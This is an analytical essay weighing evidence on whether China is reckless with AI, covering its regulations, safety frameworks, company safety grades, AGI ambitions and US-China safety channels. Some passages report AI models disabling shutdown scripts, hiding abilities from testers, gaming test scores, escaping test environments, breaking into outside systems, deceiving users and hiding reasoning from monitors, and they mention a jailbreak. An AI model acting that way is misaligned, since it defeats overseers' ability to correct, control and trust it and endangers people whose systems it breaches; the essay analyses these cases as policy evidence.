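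The new AI channel could be suspended in a crisis, when the two countries would need it most, as an older safety channel was. The two militaries have a 1998 agreement to discuss accidents at sea and in the air, and their officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. But the meetings had stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. If Beijing or Washington kept the AI channel open during a serious dispute, that would be better evidence of its caution than the decision to create the channel, because it would be giving up a way to show its anger.

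### Offers that would reveal more

A conditional offer ("we will do this if you do") can reveal more than a request for unilateral restraint, because it removes one innocent reason for refusing, the fear of falling behind. In another invented example, being trusted is again worth 10, and a state accepts any offer that would make it lose less than that.

| Offer | Cautious state | Fearful state | Reckless state |
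|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a model alone | Costs 6: accepts | Costs 14: refuses | Costs 14: refuses |
| Matched delay without inspectors | Costs 5: accepts | Costs 11: refuses | Costs 2: accepts and cheats |
| Matched delay with inspectors | Costs 4: accepts | Costs 6: accepts | Costs 13: refuses |

Offering a rival an agreement without inspectors is a misleading test of its caution. A cautious state refuses because it expects the other side to cheat, while a reckless state signs because it plans to cheat itself. If the agreement includes inspectors, the cautious state signs and the reckless one refuses. But a state that isn't convinced AI is dangerous might also refuse, so Washington would have to discuss the evidence of danger with Beijing before treating a refusal as a sign of recklessness.

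The terms of a *matched pause* also matter. If both countries stopped on the same day, the United States would keep its lead, and a cautious China could refuse for that reason alone. They could instead agree not to build models above a certain level of capability. China would give up nothing until it reached that level, so accepting would be little evidence of its caution. Refusing would be good evidence of recklessness, especially if Beijing accepted that models above the limit were dangerous. Washington's acceptance would be more informative, because American developers would reach the limit first and have to stop there while China caught up.

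Shared incident reports would test whether a government will embarrass itself for the sake of safety. Reporting an accident that the other side already knows about causes little further embarrassment, so the useful reports are of accidents a government could have kept quiet. Neither side can count incidents it has never heard of, but each can check the other's reports against incidents it has discovered secretly. Suppose cautious states report 80% of their serious incidents and reckless states 20%. If Washington secretly knew of five Chinese incidents and Beijing reported four of them, that result would be 64 times as likely if Beijing were cautious as if it were reckless. This would raise a 50% estimate that Beijing is cautious to about 98%. The calculation assumes that Beijing decided on each report separately and couldn't guess which incidents Washington knew about. A cautious government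 might also hide accidents to protect military secrets.

*Mutual inspection* might show whether a data center is running a training job that its government promised to stop. The 1987 missile treaty let Soviet and American inspectors watch each other's missile factories for years. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a model, and inspectors might learn secrets that a cautious state has good reason to keep. If exposed secrets added 5 to the cost of the last offer in the table, both the fearful state and the reckless one would refuse it. Inspections that measured chips and electricity without examining the models would reveal fewer secrets and so give a better test.

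An offer can also be evidence that the government making it is serious, but only if acceptance would require that government to give up something it values. If Washington proposes terms that it knows Beijing will reject, it can blame Beijing for the failure without having risked anything, and Beijing can do the same.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). They could start by agreeing in writing on what counts as an AI incident and which office will answer calls about one. This would require so little that signing would hardly distinguish a cautious government from a reckless one, but a government that refused would find it hard to explain why it had wanted a channel for those calls.

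## Testing the claim that China is reckless with AI

In an interview that CBS broadcast on November 8, 2026, President Trump said the United States was leading in AI and added, "China has no guardrails, by the way." His party had lost both houses of Congress five days earlier, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he was ready to work with Democrats on safeguards but opposed any regulation that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

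People who call China reckless with AI usually rely on several smaller claims like this one, and evidence reaches some of them much better than others:

- China has no restrictions comparable to American ones.
- Its leaders don't discuss losing control of AI.
- Its companies do little safety testing.
- It is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).
- It would not stop if someone warned it of a danger.

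Outsiders can at least partly check the first four. The last is a claim about attitude, and people mostly infer it from the others.

### What Chinese law restricts

Taken literally, Trump's remark is false. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Companies must register any service they offer the public that can influence opinion, and must have the service assessed for safety. This covers nearly every chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. In the first stage of an enforcement campaign in 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products.

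Trump may instead have meant that no law binds Xi. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, replied that Beijing did have the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump answered that whatever Xi says is law there, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. In September he had told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports. If that is his complaint, he is largely right, since Chinese courts don't overrule the Party's leaders. But the lack of legal limits only makes Xi's attitude more important, without showing what it is. Xi can halt any laboratory with one order, so he has more power to restrain AI development than an American president does, if he chooses to use it.

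*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) paraphrases Trump as saying that China had "no such restrictions". This version of the claim compares China with the United States, so testing it also requires looking at American rules. According to Lautier, Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge AI laws passed by states such as California in court. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. China has stricter requirements for launching a chatbot, but California's law addresses catastrophic risks more directly.

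The Chinese registration tests mostly concern a model's output. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of harmful output, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The list of harms begins with threats to the political order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A model could pass all of these tests and still be able to break out of its developer's computers.

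A government that wanted to control what its citizens read would write such rules whether or not it worried about runaway AI. The rules therefore refute Trump's remark but provide little evidence about whether China is reckless, since a reckless government would be about as likely to write them as a careful one. They also apply only when a company offers a service to the public, and a model could cause serious trouble while its developer is still training or testing it.

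Beijing can hold products back. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The delay set them back when they were already behind OpenAI. Beijing accepted this setback mainly to protect its control over information, so the episode is better evidence of its power over companies than of its fear of catastrophe.

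Newer Chinese rules address dangers closer to those that worry American researchers. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper behavior. China is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told reporters that it would be the world's first.

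How strongly that standard suggests caution will depend on its final text. A rule requiring developers to prove, before selling an agent, that they can shut it down would have little to do with censorship, but even a reckless government might want one because customers don't want agents that ignore instructions. A limit on training models above a certain capability would be better evidence of caution, since it would bring no commercial benefit.

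### Whether China's leaders discuss losing control

Chinese officials have discussed this danger in writing since at least September 2024, when a national standards committee working under the CAC's guidance said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power. A year later, the committee added that an AI system might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence.

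The committee (TC260) published a third version on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the danger as already present. It cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from testers, and broke into outside computer systems to improve their test scores. It also calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks.

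Elsewhere, though, the drafters call innovation the first priority, and they list export controls as a safety risk because other countries could use them to cut off chips and software. They also warn that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that nobody can then update every copy. Most of China's leading developers release open models, and Beijing hasn't stopped them. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, points out that the framework also covers ideological security and "cognitive warfare". When Chinese officials promise to keep AI under control, they are partly promising to keep it from weakening the state's control over society.

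The framework is guidance, so companies don't break the law by ignoring it. But it shows that the concern reaches beyond speeches to foreigners. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for "early warning and emergency response systems" and said that AI must always be under human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Two months later the committee repeated that passage almost word for word. Xi had already used much the same wording at a Politburo study session in April 2025.

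This repetition makes the concern look more like settled policy, but it also means that the speech and the framework aren't independent evidence. The committee also issued the framework in English, and Thorbecke thinks that version was clearly aimed at Western readers.

A memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, lists twelve encouraging signs from China, nearly all of them public statements. In one, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". A critic of Beijing could list just as many times when officials and state media dismissed American warnings as fearmongering. Either list would be picked from thousands of statements, so its length is almost no evidence of whether China is reckless.

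China's leaders do, however, discuss losing control of AI. This is less reassuring than it seems, because an actor is reckless in the strict sense only if it knows about the danger. Suppose an analyst thinks China is equally likely to be cautious, fearful, reckless or unconvinced, and then learns that it has published the framework and is racing anyway. The chances in the second column are invented.

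| Type | Chance of publishing the framework | Probability after seeing it | Probability after also seeing it race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 35% | 0% |
| Fearful | 0.8 | 31% | 47% |
| Reckless | 0.6 | 23% | 35% |
| Unconvinced | 0.3 | 12% | 18% |

If racing were the only evidence, each of the last three types would have a probability of 33%. The framework nearly halves the probability that China doesn't believe in the danger, with most of the difference going to the fearful type and a little to the reckless type. Slightly different numbers would make the reckless type's share fall instead, but a government that publishes warnings can less plausibly claim ignorance of the danger.

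Chan's view that China's leaders doubt the danger may still be right, because committees can write warnings that their superiors never take seriously. Minutes of the Politburo's discussions would be far better evidence of what the leaders believe than a fourth version of the framework.

### How much Chinese companies test

The claim that Chinese companies do little safety testing has more support. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, graded eight developers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.

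| Developer | Country | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 |

The three Chinese companies score near the bottom, but so do two American ones. Anthropic's lead over Meta is more than ten times as large as Meta's lead over Alibaba, so knowing which company built a model is more useful than knowing its country of origin. None of the eight companies got better than a D on planning for the most extreme dangers, including loss of control.

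These grades depend heavily on what companies publish. A Chinese laboratory that tested its models thoroughly but did not publish the results would score badly, and American reviewers may miss documents that exist only in Chinese.

Outsiders can avoid that problem by testing the models themselves. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing office, reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. Such a large difference is hard to attribute to the agency's choice of tests, and other researchers can download R1 and check. But DeepSeek has since replaced that model. The test also measured misuse by people, so it provides little evidence about whether a more powerful model would escape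 its developer's control.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined an international pledge in May 2024 to publish a framework for handling severe risks before a summit in Paris the following February. It missed the deadline, as did the French company Mistral. This evidence is limited but clear, because the promise was specific and had a date.

There is some evidence of Chinese testing too. DeepSeek published detailed safety results for R1 in the journal Nature in September 2025, though it had released the model eight months earlier. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for deception, self-replication and other dangers well beyond political content.

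Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is the clearest recent case of a Chinese company holding something back for safety reasons. But Z.ai could still sell access to the model through its own servers, so the delay probably cost it little. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen 4 closed is even weaker evidence of caution, because a company earns more from a model that its customers can't run for free. According to Thorbecke, Chinese agents have also behaved deceptively and escaped test environments, much as American ones have.

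Poor testing has several possible causes. A company that knowingly took risks to save time would skip tests, but so would one that doubted the danger or was short of staff and computing power. Chinese developers can also argue that a model several months behind the best American ones needs less testing, because the world has already lived with equally capable models. This argument is weaker for open models, because Z.ai can't recall files that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

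### Whether China is racing to general intelligence

The Chinese government's main AI plan, AI Plus, focuses on putting AI to use. The State Council published it in August 2025, with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation, and it never mentions AGI.

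Americans who doubt that China is racing often cite the absence of AGI from its plan for getting factories and hospitals to use AI. This is some evidence for their view, but such a plan might leave out AGI even if China were racing. If a government that wasn't racing would omit it 90% of the time and one that was racing would omit it 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. That would raise a 50% estimate that Beijing isn't racing to 60%.

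In April 2023 China's Politburo told officials to pay attention to developing 通用人工智能 and to preventing risks. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the chatbots that had just become popular. Depending on the translation, an American reader could therefore conclude either that China's leaders have endorsed an AI race or that they haven't.

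The founders of Chinese AI companies are much less ambiguous about their goals. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has promised superintelligence. Founders in both China and California also say such things to attract engineers and investors. But DeepSeek spends much of its effort on basic research, which is consistent with the goal Liang stated.

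Chinese work on AI that improves itself may also be easy for outsiders to miss. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks many Westerners don't realize how far along China is, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If so, analysts who search Chinese papers for translations of American phrases will underestimate the effort.

Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the evidence about the state is mixed. American politicians tend not to distinguish between the companies and the state when they say that "China" is racing. To show that the state is racing too, one would need evidence that it is directing chips, money or people specifically towards AGI. Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project.

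### Whether China would stop if warned

China's leaders have not yet had to decide whether to stop a powerful Chinese model after a serious accident. The Standard reports that Beijing has pushed since early 2026 to bring AI into every industry, and that its approach differs from Western calls to slow or pause the most capable models. But a country that thinks it is several months behind could take this approach without being reckless.

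China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. His statement best fits the fearful actor, because fear of a rival's AI gives someone a reason to want his own side to catch up, but a cautious official could also have written it.

Analysts can look at how China has handled other dangerous technologies, where its leaders did have to choose between speed and safety. On March 16, 2011, five days after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. It resumed approvals about 19 months later, in October 2012, at first only for plants on the coast. Construction continued at most of the sites that already had approval, but China still slowed an important programme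 because of an accident in another country.

In January 2007, the Chinese military destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile. The test left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, which endangered other countries' spacecraft and China's own. The United States had also destroyed a satellite with a missile in 1985, but that test left much less lasting debris.

Both cases show how much D, the model's term for the harm from a rival's victory, can affect a decision. China could burn coal while it paused nuclear approvals, and no foreign power would gain a military advantage from the delay. The satellite test was part of a military competition with the United States, and China accepted the danger. AI looks more like the satellite test to anyone who thinks AI will decide future wars. But two cases chosen from many can't establish a pattern, and the satellite test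 took place before Xi came to power.

A warning also helps only if the other side takes the call. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and they declined the call. The refusal suggests that an American warning might go unanswered in the first hours of an AI emergency, though it doesn't show that Chinese officers are willing to gamble with AI.

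### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Evidence is more useful the more its likelihood depends on whether a government is cautious or reckless. By this standard, six common kinds of source rank roughly as follows.

| Rank | Source | Why it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responses to AI incidents | Leaders must choose between speed and safety | Rare, and easy to hide |
| 2 | Budgets and staffing | Money spent on safety can't go elsewhere | Much safety work also improves products |
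| 3 | Domestic-language documents | Officials and companies have to act on them | Enforcement may be weak, and foreigners read them too |
| 4 | Conduct with other dangerous technologies | Leaders made real choices | Different stakes, and often different leaders |
| 5 | Surveys of researchers | They can show whether experts believe in the danger | Researchers don't make the decisions |
| 6 | Public statements | They show what a government wants others to think | Either kind of government would make them |

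Responses to incidents come first because they are the closest evidence of the choice that matters. This evidence is especially weak in China's case because a laboratory or ministry could deal with an accident without telling anyone. An analyst who hasn't heard of any Chinese shutdowns can't tell whether there were no accidents, accidents that didn't lead to shutdowns, or shutdowns that weren't announced.

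Safety budgets would be the best routine evidence if outsiders could see them. China set up its AI safety institute, CnAISDA, largely by linking existing universities and laboratories, so it is hard to tell how much of its members' spending is new, or how many people work on the risk of losing control of AI rather than on content. Chinese and American companies can also relabel ordinary quality control as safety research.

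The ranking of domestic documents above public statements depends on small differences in wording. On September 15, 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing put equal emphasis on AI development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Framework 3.0, released the day before, uses nearly the same phrase but then makes innovation the first priority. A Chinese company would learn from the framework, but not from Guo's statement, which to favor if development and security conflicted. A binding rule ranks higher still, because officials can punish a company that breaks it.

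How a country has handled other technologies is arguably better evidence than documents when the stakes are similar, but they rarely are. Surveys are limited because researchers in China may be careful about contradicting official policy, and most international surveys recruit people who publish at the large international conferences. Surveys could still help to distinguish a country that is unconvinced of the danger from one that is reckless. A 2024 Ipsos poll found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The poll covered the general public, but if China's engineers and officials share that optimism, much of what looks like recklessness could be a low estimate of the danger.

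### Reckless compared with whom?

American developers have produced far more of the best kind of evidence because they have had more known accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another OpenAI agent bypassed the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

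OpenAI then cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In late November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

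These decisions are evidence that American companies will sometimes stop, even when it puts them at a competitive disadvantage. According to thezvi, cancelling the release left Anthropic in a strong position, and giving ground to a competitor is one of the better signs of caution. If Anthropic's six weeks delay the release by the same amount, they will use up about a sixth to a third of a four-to-eight-month lead over China.

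But a reckless company might have made some of the same decisions. Altman told CNBC that withholding the model was part of the "normal course" of business, because users wouldn't have liked it. OpenAI also hopes to train future models from the same base, so it has mostly delayed its work rather than abandoned it. All the stops so far have been short or have concerned one model.

Some current and former staff at these companies aren't reassured. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. OpenAI fired three safety researchers at about the same time. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their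 most advanced internal models can be released safely. Axios's sources said some of those models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring it.

The strict definition of recklessness is also easier to apply to Americans, because more of them have put their beliefs on record. ETV Bharat reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. An unconvinced developer can say it didn't know about the risk, but a company whose own scientists publish such estimates can't easily say that. It can still say that it is fearful, and that somebody worse would build the technology if it stopped. Altman has rejected that kind of excuse, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump told Douthat that the risk wasn't as real as people claimed,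 which would make him unconvinced.

This evidence doesn't show that American developers are more reckless than Chinese ones. Robinson could resign, publish an essay and appear on a popular podcast. A Chinese engineer who accused a leading national company of endangering humanity would take a much greater personal risk, so outsiders would hear few such accusations whether or not they were true. American companies also have the most capable models, so they would have run into the dangers first even if both countries were equally careful.

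How Chinese companies compare with American ones therefore depends on which part of the claim is being tested. Chinese companies must do more than American ones before they release a chatbot. In the December 2025 grades, the best American companies disclose more about safety than any Chinese company, while the worst disclose about as much as the Chinese ones. Only American developers have publicly stopped work on leading models after accidents, and no one knows what Chinese developers would have done in their place.

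In the table below, strength means how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one.

| Part of the claim | Best evidence | Direction | Strength | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China has no comparable restrictions | Compulsory tests and registration since 2023, with enforcement | Against | Strong, but mostly about political control | Proof that leading developers can ignore the rules |
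| Its leaders don't discuss loss of control | Xi's remarks to the Politburo in 2025; Framework 3.0 | Against | Strong on what they say, weak on what they believe | Internal records showing that leaders dismiss the danger |
| Its companies do little safety testing | Low disclosure grades; CAISI's jailbreak results | For, though Meta and xAI score about as badly | Moderate | Chinese developers letting outsiders test models before release and publish the results |
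| It is racing to AGI | Founders' stated goals; AI Plus's silence | For some companies, unclear for the state | Moderate for companies, weak for the state | A state project that pools chips for AGI, or an official limit on capability |
| It would not stop if warned | The nuclear pause of 2011 and the satellite test of 2007 | Neither | Very weak | Beijing's response to a serious accident with a leading Chinese model, or to an offer of matched limits with inspectors |
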